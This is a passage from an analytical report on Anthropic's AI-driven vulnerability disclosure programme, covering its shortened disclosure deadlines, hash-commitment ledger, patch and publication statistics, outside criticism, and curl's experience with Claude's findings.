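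In a more recent study, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when someone published exploit code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies showed no greater urgency to fix the problem. This is good evidence against publishing working attacks early, but weaker evidence against deadlines, since a finder can describe a flaw at the deadline and withhold the exploit, as CERT/CC chose to do in 2000.

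### Anthropic's old and new rules

For flaws it reports before 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details 90 days after the report, or after a patch if that comes first. For later reports, the deadline is 30 days for flaws of critical or high severity and 45 days for the rest. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of the previous 30. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days instead of 45.

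Suppose Anthropic reports the Pixread flaw, which it and the volunteers both rate as high severity. The old rules apply if it sends the report on New Year's Eve, and the new rules apply if it sends it the next day.

| Event | Report sent on 31 December 2026 | Report sent on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteers do not reply, so Anthropic seeks a coordinator | 30 January | 16 January |
| No patch exists, so details are due | 31 March | 31 January |
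| The volunteers are close to a patch and get an extension | 14 April | 14 February |
| They release a patch on 15 January, and full technical details follow | 1 March | 14 February |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, so details are due | 7 January | 8 January |

A one-day difference in when a flaw is reported cuts the time allowed for writing a patch by two months. If the volunteers produce a patch by 15 January, the new rules shorten the wait for full details by only 15 days.

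The extension in the table is 14 days under both versions, and maintainers get it only if they ask for it and are making progress. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days and may allow seven more if the maintainers are working on either. Its usual limits on the number of reports per project never apply to these flaws.

The severity rating matters more now that the deadline depends on it. Every flaw used to have the same 90 days, but a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium now gets 15 more, which would move Pixread's deadline to 15 February. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when it differs from its own. Such differences may be common, since maintainers in Garrity's comparison rated far fewer flaws as high or critical than Claude did. Some maintainers may sincerely think a flaw is minor, but the extra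 time gives all of them a reason to rate it that way.

Anthropic has also kept considerable discretion. It only "aims" to meet its deadlines and may depart from them for "a compelling security-related reason". It also reserves the right to adjust them in extenuating circumstances, such as an exceptionally complex repair. After a patch, it can wait longer to publish details if the fix is hard to install or must reach a very large number of users. It will agree a timetable with the vendor for software in critical infrastructure and for flaws whose repair requires a change to an internet standard. These are sensible reasons to wait, but Google publishes a list of its exceptions with the number of days for each, while Anthropic promises to explain an adjustment only "as appropriate".

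The new deadlines also do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual check by an outside firm. If it counts similar reports as unreviewed in 2027, most of its findings could fall outside the new deadlines.

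### Did the old policy contradict itself?

In June, Garrity argued in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that two sentences in the old policy appeared to contradict each other. In the first, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first". In the second, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. In the Pixread example, Anthropic would publish on 15 January, the day of the patch, under the first sentence and on 1 March under the second.

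The sentences are compatible if they refer to different amounts of detail. Anthropic could name the project and the type of bug when the patch comes out, then explain 45 days later how an attack would work. Anthropic's stated reason for the delay supports this reading, since it wants users to install the patch before "detailed exploitation information" is public.

But Anthropic described the policy differently in May. It wrote in its Glasswing update that the industry publishes new flaws 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, around 45 days after the patch, and that its own policy "takes this approach". It did not mention a first notice on the day of the patch. If the update is right, "whichever comes first" is a mistake. The 90 days also start when the flaw is discovered in the update but when it is reported in the policy, and weeks or months can pass between the two. Garrity's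 criticism of the drafting is therefore fair, even though a charitable reader can make sense of the policy.

The new version has the same two sentences with smaller numbers, which make the problem worse for serious flaws. Under the old rules, if a patch came in the first 45 days, the wait after it ended by day 90. Under the new rules, the 30-day wait after a patch ends later than the 30-day deadline unless the maintainers fix the flaw on the day they hear of it. For the Pixread flaw in the table's last column, an outsider could call publication late after 15 January, 31 January or 14 February. Project Zero avoids the problem by giving worked examples with day numbers, and Anthropic could do the same in a sentence or two.

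### Thirty days or ninety?

Anthropic's main argument for shorter windows is rediscovery. Its November notice says older policies assumed that two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently, and that this assumption no longer holds. That description of older policies doesn't quite fit Project Zero, which gave rediscovery as a reason for having deadlines at all, because attackers were regularly finding or buying the same flaws its own researchers found. AI may well have made rediscovery much more common, but Anthropic says only that the rate is rising, not by how much.

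Some evidence supports this. Garrity noted that the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's ledger lists other bugs that were patched before Anthropic reported them. Outside researchers may have found those too, or the maintainers may have found them themselves. According to Anthropic, models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. As more models reach that level, more people can find a given bug.

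The urgency depends on which models can find the flaw. In AISI's tests, downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by at least four months. If only the newest closed model can find a flaw, downloadable models probably won't find it within a 90-day window, though a competitor's closed model might. If older models can find it, others could use them to do so from the first day, and even a 30-day window may be long.

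Anthropic's case for a shorter wait after a patch is stronger. Google Project Zero thinks a public source-code patch is usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. Its researchers found that attackers quickly work out the full details even when the vendor and the finder withhold them. Defenders can rarely do the same analysis, and they ask for more information to decide which patches to install first. Mythos Preview's 31-minute exploit for a flaw in Windows suggests that this work has become much easier for attackers. If so, withholding the details for 45 days mostly keeps them from defenders.

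Publishing a flaw when the deadline passes without a patch exposes users who have no fix to install. Google has long defended this practice by arguing that it publishes very few unpatched flaws, and that turning one of its reports into a real attack takes skilled work that most criminals would rather avoid. AI weakens both arguments. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws, so even a small share of missed deadlines would leave many of them public and unpatched. Mythos Preview's exploits for known Linux flaws show that a model can now do much of the skilled work. That ability makes early publication riskier, although it also makes long secrecy risky.

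The case for 30 days therefore depends on whether maintainers can meet the deadline. The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for patching serious bugs doesn't show that they can, because it covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws by then.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 84 flaws that the team reported in 2026, at least 30 days before 3 November. Vendors had fixed 18 of them, about a fifth, within 30 days. Six flaws were unfixed after 90 days, five of them in Google's own products. Companies such as Samsung and Apple often took two months or more, but they were working to a 90-day deadline, so the list doesn't show how fast they could have fixed the flaws. Project Zero is moving towards a 30-day deadline, and its list will then show whether repair times fall.

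Volunteers don't look slow on the same list, where all ten fixes for the Linux kernel, FreeType (which draws fonts) and libheif (which opens images) took 31 days or less. But Project Zero sends each of these projects only a handful of reports a year. By November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of more than seven each, and maintainers had replied to 3,635 of them. When Anthropic announced the shorter windows, it also gave 30 more days to maintainers who had already missed the old deadline. Zorz noted that those flaws had gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

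Anthropic accepts that the change will add to the pressure on maintainers. It promises to suggest a patch where possible, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. A good patch could save a volunteer days of work, though someone still has to test and release it.

Slow installation is a reason to wait after a patch before publishing a flaw's details. Vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws on Project Zero's list, but the team could name the day the first user's device was protected for only 11 of them. For the other 46, nobody outside the vendors can say how long users remained exposed. If Pixread's patch takes four months to reach a phone, the flaw's details will be public for most of that time whether Anthropic waits 30 days or 45. Early notices like those Google is testing might help the phone's owner more, because they prompt phone makers to prepare.

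An agreed pace also carries a risk that the deadlines do not limit, because they start only when Anthropic sends a report. In June, Garrity calculated that the company would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate findings at its pace until then. A flaw that waits a year in that queue and then gets a 30-day window has been open to rediscovery for 13 months, compared with 15 under the old deadline.

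## How can a developer prove it holds a finding it will not yet reveal?

While a flaw waits in that queue or in its disclosure window, outsiders have only the developer's word that it exists. A hash commitment, the digital fingerprint of a secret document, lets them check part of the developer's claim later. Anthropic published 15 commitments on 7 April, in the technical post accompanying the Glasswing announcement, and has since put thousands more in its ledger.

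### Hiding and binding

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a digest or hash. Anthropic uses functions from SHA-3, a public standard, so anyone can repeat the calculation on an ordinary computer. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one.

A commitment has to hide the document, so that nobody can recover the text from the digest. It also has to bind the developer, so that the developer cannot swap in a different document later. Without binding, a developer could announce an unnamed flaw in an image library, wait until somebody else published one, and claim it had meant that flaw.

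Carlini and colleagues base both properties on "pre-image resistance", the difficulty of finding a document that produces a given digest. Strictly, binding needs a stronger property, collision resistance, which is the difficulty of finding any two documents that share a digest. A dishonest developer can choose both documents, and finding such a pair is easier than matching a given digest. It is still infeasible for the April digests, which are 224 bits long. Finding a pair would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or more than 150 million years for a billion computers each making a billion attempts a second.

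### From a finding to a ledger entry

Suppose Anthropic's model finds the unchecked image width in Pixread on 3 June 2026. The company fills in a finding document with the fields that Anthropic lists in its guide to the dashboard:

| Field | Pixread's entry |
|---|---|
| Finding identifier | "ANT-2026-" followed by eight letters and digits |
| Project | Pixread |
| Creation time, discovery time | Two times on 3 June |
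| Title | Image width used without a check |
| Bug class | Out-of-bounds write (writing past the end of the memory set aside) |
| Target commit | The exact saved version of the code that the model examined |
| Location | The file and line |
| Claude's severity rating | High |
| Outside firm's severity rating | Null, because no firm has reviewed it yet |
| Description, technical details, reproduction steps | Several paragraphs of text |
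| SHA-256 of the proof of concept | A digest of the image file that crashes Pixread |

The last field is itself a commitment to the file that triggers the flaw, made with an older hash function. It lets Anthropic reveal the document without releasing that file and still prove later which file it had.

The document is in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. JSON allows the same data to appear in different orders and with different spacing, and each version would have its own digest. Anthropic therefore uses one canonical form, with the fields sorted by name, no spaces between elements, and the characters stored in the standard UTF-8 encoding. A shortened Pixread document, with invented field names, would look like this:

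`{"bug_class":"oob-write","firm_severity":null,"project":"pixread","title":"Image width used without a check"}`

Anthropic runs the full document through SHA-3-512 to produce a 512-bit digest, usually written as 128 hexadecimal characters. It enters the digest in the ledger with a date, and adds the severity ratings once it has reported the flaw. When the disclosure window closes, the entry gains the flaw's identifier, which links to a page called a finding card. There, readers can download the original document and find links to any public advisory.

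### Could someone guess the document?

A hash doesn't hide a document that is short or predictable. If the document held only a project's name and a type of bug, an attacker could combine the 10,000 most popular open-source projects with 50 types of bug, hash all 500,000 combinations in about a second, and look for matches in the ledger. A match would show the attacker where to search for an unrepaired flaw.

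The usual protection is to add a long random value to the document before hashing it. Anthropic's list of fields does not include one, but the free text has much the same effect. Someone who has found the same Pixread bug cannot confirm that it is in the ledger, because they would have to reproduce Anthropic's description word for word, along with the exact times and the digest of the crashing image.

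Some entries may be weaker than this, because Anthropic records a field as null if it did not know the content or chose not to commit to it. A document with no description, reproduction steps or proof of concept would be much easier to guess, although a guesser would still have to get the times and the identifier right. Adding a random value to every document would remove the doubt with very little extra work.

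### Checking a revealed finding

To check the Pixread entry, a reader downloads the document from its card and computes the digest, for example with the command `openssl dgst -sha3-512` followed by the file's name. All 128 characters should match the ledger. The file has to be exactly as Anthropic published it, since even a blank line added at the end by a text editor will change the digest.

A match with today's ledger proves little by itself, because Anthropic controls both the document and the ledger. The reader needs a copy of the ledger that was saved before the reveal and contains the full digests. The front page of Anthropic's dashboard shortens each digest to 12 characters, and a developer could prepare two documents with the same shortened digest in roughly 17 million attempts, which takes a computer seconds.

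The match shows that the text has not changed. To check whether the flaw is real, the reader can follow the reproduction steps on the version of Pixread named in the document and see whether it crashes. The document also preserves the original severity ratings, so Anthropic could not quietly lower Claude's rating after the maintainers disagreed with it. If an outside firm changes its rating later, the card shows the new one next to the sealed one.

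No one outside Anthropic appears to have published such a check. Garrity compared the ledger's counts, dates and severity ratings in September, as he had in June, but he did not report recomputing any digests. A programmer could easily write a script to test every revealed entry.

### What an unopened hash leaves open

A developer can hash any file, whatever it contains. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Readers can rule out empty files, because an empty file always has the same hash and none of the 15 matches it. But the files could still contain mistaken or trivial findings, and no hash can show that Anthropic has told a maintainer anything.

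In May, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described a hash as "proof of possession" and said it was published immediately after an outside firm had validated the finding. That made the entries sound better checked than most were. Anthropic's dashboard for 22 May, which survives in a third-party copy, shows that 1,129 of the 1,596 reports sent by then had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them. A firm's severity rating next to an entry is better evidence of review, because only findings that a firm has examined have one, though readers still rely on Anthropic to publish it accurately.

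Maintainers could supply the missing evidence about reporting. If Anthropic sent the Pixread volunteers the exact document it had hashed, they could compute the hash themselves, check that it matched the published one, and announce that the entry concerned their software. The announcement would tell attackers that Pixread had an unrepaired flaw, but Google's Project Zero already reveals about as much in its early notices.

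### Who vouches for the date?

A commitment is most useful when outsiders know how old it is. The dates in the ledger's "Date committed" column come from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's "existence and commitment date" to be proved. By November it had narrowed this to the accurate claim that readers could check later details against the hashes.

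The ledger had no updates between 22 May and late August, so a Pixread hash dated 3 June could have first appeared there about 12 weeks after that date. If another researcher had published the flaw in July, Anthropic could have written its document after reading the news, and the ledger would look the same. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but readers cannot rule it out from the ledger alone.

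In June, Garrity pointed to a ledger entry for a flaw in Temporal, a program for managing long-running tasks, that had been patched before Anthropic reported it. If an outsider had recorded a hash of the finding before the patch, it would show that Anthropic found the flaw independently. Garrity also noticed that the ledger did not list the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in detail on 7 April. The FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard by November. If Anthropic added its hash only after June, the hash does not prove when the company found the flaw, because the details were already public.

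Outside records can show that a digest existed by a certain date. On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, wrote to the public oss-security mailing list that Anthropic's new ledger had up to 1,611 entries. His message is good evidence of the ledger's existence and length, but it cannot date any one finding because it does not include the digests. A full copy of the ledger in a public web archive could do so, as could a timestamping service, an outside body that signs a digest together with the time it received it.

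Anthropic already publishes one digest of the data behind each dated version of the dashboard. If that data includes the whole ledger, posting the digest to a mailing list would date all 7,349 entries that Anthropic listed on 2 November, without a separate timestamp for each. At present Anthropic publishes the digest on the dashboard itself, where its date has the same weakness as the others.

Saved copies can also differ for innocent reasons. After its August update, Anthropic switched from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some dates a day later. It also replaced the label "Reported to tracker" with "Discovered or logged", and the date under the new label can be earlier than the one under the old label.

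### Withdrawn, duplicate and corrected entries

A dishonest developer could commit to a hundred guesses and open only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic's main protection against this is a rule that it never removes a hash, so outsiders can always count the entries it has not opened. It marks the ones it has given up on:

| What happened | If the finding was still secret | If Anthropic had already revealed it |
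|---|---|---|
| Anthropic retracted it, learned that others already knew of the issue, or edited the document and so gave it a new hash | The hash and date remain, struck through and marked "withdrawn" | The identifier and advisories remain, with the date of withdrawal and, where recorded, the reason |
| It was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings | The hash and date remain, marked "duplicate" | The identifier remains, with a link to the other entry if there is one |

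Anthropic also leaves its corrections visible. An advisory number it published by mistake stays on the page, crossed out, and a wrong patch date stays on the finding's timeline in an entry that corrects it.

The ledger is weakest on findings that Anthropic withdraws while they are still secret, because readers cannot tell whether the model raised a false alarm, somebody else already knew of the bug, or an employee fixed a typing error. This affects a sizeable part of the ledger: EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates on 2 November. Anthropic could safely reveal most of the false alarms, since a report of a flaw that does not exist gives attackers little. Outsiders could then see what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

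Entries can also change after Anthropic has revealed them. In June, Garrity found CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, listed under the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. The November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic probably merged two findings of one bug or replaced an edited document. Under Anthropic's rules, the older entry should still be in the ledger with a note of what happened, so readers can check whether the company follows those rules.

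If Anthropic cancels a reveal after publication, it removes the report and the downloadable document but keeps the hash and identifiers. That makes sense for a flaw published too early, but afterwards only people who saved the document can check it against the hash.

### Has Anthropic opened the April hashes?

The fifteen hashes from April are separate from the ledger. Seven are for written reports and eight are for exploits. Their subjects include attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in encryption libraries. Anthropic's launch announcement set no deadline for revealing the documents, but Carlini and colleagues said in the technical post that they would replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For anything Anthropic had reported by 7 April, that meant 20 August at the latest.

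A copy of the post from 17 July still shows all 15 reports only as hashes. Most of the deadlines had probably not passed by then, but one report, on a way to bypass certificate checks in an encryption library, already looked late. The flaw had become public on 7 April, and Anthropic's usual wait of 45 days after a patch would have ended around 22 May. It is unclear whether Anthropic has revealed any of the 15 since July, and there is no sign that an outsider has checked one.

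Several of the flaws may already be public. The November dashboard lists a certificate bypass in Botan, an encryption library. It also lists a flaw in Firecracker that lets a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, and a FreeBSD flaw that lets an ordinary user gain full control of the system. All three resemble descriptions in the April post, but the dashboard does not link them to Anthropic's April hashes, so the matches are guesses.

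The finding cards cannot confirm those guesses. Anthropic made the April hashes with SHA-3-224 from reports and exploits, and the ledger hashes with SHA-3-512 from JSON documents. Only the original April files will match the April hashes, and Anthropic cannot black out a dangerous passage first, because any change to a file changes its hash. This is a problem for the eight exploits, which could still harm people who have not updated, and a reason to prefer the ledger's design. But Anthropic knew what the files contained when it chose the 135-day limit. Unless Anthropic reported a flaw after 23 July, the limit for that flaw had passed by 5 December, and its hash in the post should now be a link.

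## How many of the reported flaws were fixed and published?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Only 217 were listed as fixed in its ledger. These numbers cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, not flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their products.

Much of the outside scrutiny comes from Garrity, who reviewed the results for VulnCheck in April, June, September and November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its posts by offering a product demonstration, so it benefits when a harsh review attracts attention. But Garrity keeps his list of CVE records in a public repository, and anyone can compare his other figures with Anthropic's pages. Those pages support some of his criticisms, while others arise because he misread Anthropic's labels.

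### From candidate to patch

The May and November figures below come mostly from Anthropic's dashboard. The August figures come from Garrity and EconoTimes, and the October figures come from the launch of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. A dash means that these sources do not give the number.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 8 October | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | over 29,000 | 37,966 |
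| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | about 6,000 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | – | – | 1,862 |
| Reported without one | 1,129 | – | nearly 5,000 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 2,298 (from the ledger) | – | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | – | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 421 | – | 629 |
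| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | – | 217 |

By November, the firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent maintainers 31% of the confirmed findings, along with the 3,225 that no firm had checked. Maintainers had replied to 71% of all reports and patched 12% of the flaws. By May, they had replied to 91% of reports and patched 6% of the flaws.

The success rate depends heavily on what the patches are divided by:

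| The 629 patches as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| The 5,087 flaws reported by 2 November | 12% |
| The 2,298 flaws reported by 26 August | 27%, if every patch was for one of these |

The 1.7% is a poor measure of repair work because nobody had told maintainers about most of the candidates. The 12% is fairer, but more than half of the reports were less than ten weeks old. The 27% adjusts for that, but it is too high if maintainers patched any of the newer reports. Some of the August reports later turned out to be duplicates, which would raise the share. Even so, most of the flaws that maintainers had known about for two months or more probably had no known patch.

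VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes in the ledger with the 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". That rate, 0.6%, uses the smallest available numerator and the largest available denominator.

The dashboard gained 208 patches between Garrity's last two reviews. He concluded that fixes had stalled, based on the ledger, which gained only 15 fixes in that time. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day both from May to August and from August to November, but reports rose from about seven a day in the first period to about 41 in the second. At three patches a day, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would take about four years to fix. Maintainers will reject some of these reports, so the real backlog is smaller, but it was growing quickly.

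### Confirmed flaws with no deadline

A confirmed flaw has no deadline until Anthropic reports it. By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review, up from a difference of 1,259 in May. Anthropic wrote in May that it had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

Some of the 4,147 will never need a report, because someone else had already reported the bug or two findings describe the same one. The ledger is meant to hold a hash for every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders should be able to use it to estimate how many remain. But only 193 entries were awaiting a report. Even if all the entries marked duplicate or withdrawn also came from this group, nearly 1,900 confirmed findings would have no ledger entry. (This assumes that Anthropic does not count the same finding as both confirmed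 by a firm and reported without review.) Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has ruled these out, has yet to process them, or is holding them for later.

### Duplicates and the true positive rate

The ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in August and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses that label only for repeats of its own findings, and marks bugs already known to others as "withdrawn". Garrity took the increase as proof of his September warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but the duplicate label doesn't cover such cases.

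Withdrawn entries rose from 245 to 419, so Garrity's warning may still be partly right. But Anthropic also withdraws entries for other reasons, and most withdrawn entries don't show which reason applied. Garrity's 18 cases of flaws patched before Anthropic reported them are clearer evidence that waiting has a downside.

Anthropic said many of the duplicates were findings it had already reported, so maintainers had received the same bug more than once. In October it put the number of reports sent without review at nearly 5,000. By November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the number was 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates, which suggests that most duplicates went to maintainers who had agreed to take findings in bulk.

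Garrity also questions how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. The rate counts duplicates of real bugs as confirmed, so they don't lower it.

A stronger reason to question the rate is that the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 between August and November, while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. If the firms had confirmed every new finding they reviewed and left their earlier verdicts alone, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. So either the firms reversed some rejections or Anthropic removed rejected findings from the total. Either could be legitimate, for instance if several rejected findings turned out to be the same mistake. Anthropic explains in its notes why three other totals fell in November but does not mention this discrepancy.

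The rate also does not apply to the 31,590 candidates that no firm had reviewed. Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, and the firms might reject more of the rest.

### How serious were the flaws?

Claude rates each flaw's severity before anyone else sees it, and outside firms and maintainers have often rated it lower. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Claude rated high or critical. They agreed with that rating for 62.4% and rejected 9.4% as not real.

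The result was much better in the November dashboard, where the firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Of the 1,430 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. Claude's critical ratings were less reliable, as the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302.

Claude may have become better at rating, but selection could also explain much of the improvement. The November comparison includes only reviewed findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones when deciding what to report. If a firm reduced a rating from high to low, Anthropic was less likely to report the flaw, so the disagreement was less likely to appear in the comparison.

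Selection also affects Garrity's comparison, in which maintainers gave much lower ratings than Claude. Maintainers usually give a rating when they publish an advisory. Reports they dismissed as ordinary bugs often have no rating, so the true gap may be wider.

Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to rules that individual projects apply and that Claude cannot see. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. Garrity complained in June that the ledger omits the components of CVSS, the standard scoring system for severity. With those components, readers could see whether Claude had overestimated the damage from an attack or underestimated how hard it would be to carry out.

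### Why the ledger shows so few fixes

The ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard shows 629 patches as of the same date. Part of the gap is deliberate. The dashboard counts a patch once Anthropic knows about it, but the flaw stays hidden in the ledger until its window closes, generally 45 days after the patch.

This delay explains only about half of the gap. The dashboard showed 421 patches by 26 August, and the 45 days had ended for all of them by 10 October. Apart from any exceptions, the ledger should have shown about 421 fixes by 2 November. The delay can account for the 208 patches counted since August, but another 204 remain unexplained.

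Anthropic may have extended the wait for patches that are hard to install, as its policy allows. Some of the 204 may also be duplicates, since Anthropic removed duplicates from the reported total but does not mention whether it removed them from the patched total. Or the ledger may be out of date. In September, Garrity found 70 CVE records on Anthropic's separate CVE list and 82 in the main ledger. For GitHub Security Advisories, the two counts were 49 and 77. He suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that people had not checked it enough, though mismatched totals are weak evidence of how it was made.

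Garrity's November review counts 7,349 findings, or 19.4% of the candidates, as "made public". That is every entry in the ledger, including 193 with only a hash and a date and 4,866 for flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. For most of these, the public can see a severity rating but not the affected software. If "made public" means that readers can identify the flaw and the software, the 217 fixed entries are a much better guide. By that definition, VulnCheck, a harsh critic, greatly overstated how much Anthropic had published.

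*Infosecurity Magazine* more accurately described the 7,349 as entries in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides them into reported, fixed, unreported, duplicate and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment before the article appeared.

The dashboard no longer directly counts published flaws. In May it showed 88 "security advisories published", but by November it instead showed 733 identifiers "assigned" (230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories). The new total includes identifiers for flaws that are still secret, and one flaw can have both kinds. Anthropic listed only about 95 of the 230 CVE numbers on the page and said the others belonged to flaws still in their disclosure window or to records not yet published.

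### CVE records outside the ledger

Maintainers can publish a flaw themselves, so published flaws can also be found outside the ledger. Garrity searches CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel for credits to Anthropic. By November he had found 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. He noted that this was more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

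The 442 and the 217 fixes cover different work. VulnCheck's first review, in April, listed 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, only one of which was explicitly tied to Glasswing. Thirty had appeared before Glasswing began, including 28 for Firefox. The 442 presumably still include those 28, but none of them is on Anthropic's November list, which covers its open-source disclosure programme. Anthropic's count of 230 CVE numbers is a better comparison with the 442 than the 217 fixes, and the gap is smaller.

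Garrity had found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 flaws, one of them a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. He argues that this undermines Anthropic's account of the danger. His finding shows that publishing these flaws has not so far led to widespread attacks, but coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent such attacks, normally by releasing a patch before the details. The 442 also exclude every flaw that is still secret, so they cannot show what would have happened if attackers had used Mythos Preview first.

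### Late publication

In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still hidden in the ledger after passing Anthropic's 90-day deadline. He counted another 168 that would reach the deadline within 30 days, a period he called "the real test".

The ledger's next version was dated 26 August, about seven weeks after the last of the 168 flaws came due. Extensions could have accounted for two of those weeks, and maintainers may have published some of the flaws themselves. But the ledger didn't show which flaws had extensions and which were late.

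The August version suggests that many more flaws were overdue by then. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than 90 days earlier. It knew of 421 patches in total and had withdrawn or merged 247 entries. Even if all of those belonged to the May group, more than 900 flaws had passed 90 days without a known patch. Under the standard deadline, Anthropic should have published them unpatched, yet the ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed and listed nearly 2,100 as reported but not fixed.

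This estimate could be too high for two reasons. Some of the 900 may have been duplicates that Anthropic had not yet noticed. Also, Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports at maintainers' request, and no outside firm had checked them. If Anthropic did not apply the 90-day deadline to these, far fewer flaws were late. Publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once would have been reckless, and Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions. But Anthropic did not publish a list of exceptions, so outsiders could not tell a justified delay from a missed deadline.

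Anthropic has updated the dashboard more often since the 96-day gap between May and August, with updates on 2 October and 2 November. EconoTimes was still citing the November figures on 30 November, in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

### What one maintainer received

The best account from a project that received findings comes from curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had it scanned with Mythos Preview in the spring. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that the model found one vulnerability. Garrity reports that the model produced five findings in all, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

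In late October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that an automated email on 5 November reported 45 security vulnerabilities, of which Claude had rated one as medium and 44 as low. The email also included 23 bugs that Anthropic did not present as vulnerabilities.

The curl team went through all 45:

| The team's verdict | Number |
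|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| A real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report proposed replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. VulnCheck's November review gives different figures (19 of 34 reports rejected and six confirmed) because it appeared before the team had finished.

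These results help explain how Anthropic can announce a true positive rate above 90% while critics call its findings underwhelming. Of Claude's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. The other 36 (80%) identified ordinary bugs, compared with an average of 43% of reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that Claude's reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The curl team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it would previously have accepted some of the 36.

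Curl's 11% is not a reliable estimate for Anthropic's other findings. People have examined curl's code unusually closely for decades, and the scan found almost nothing that even Claude rated as serious. The outside firms concentrate on flaws that Claude rates high or critical, and none had checked the curl reports.

The curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems by 18 November, less than two weeks after the email. Few projects can work that fast, but Stenberg maintains curl full-time and has several colleagues. A few of Claude's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. Stenberg said that the bugs were mostly theoretical and that users had never run into them. He may reconsider curl's participation if later findings are as trivial.

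If Anthropic counts these repairs the way it counts others, its next dashboard could add about 40 patched vulnerabilities in curl, although curl's maintainers recognise five.

### Who does the checking?

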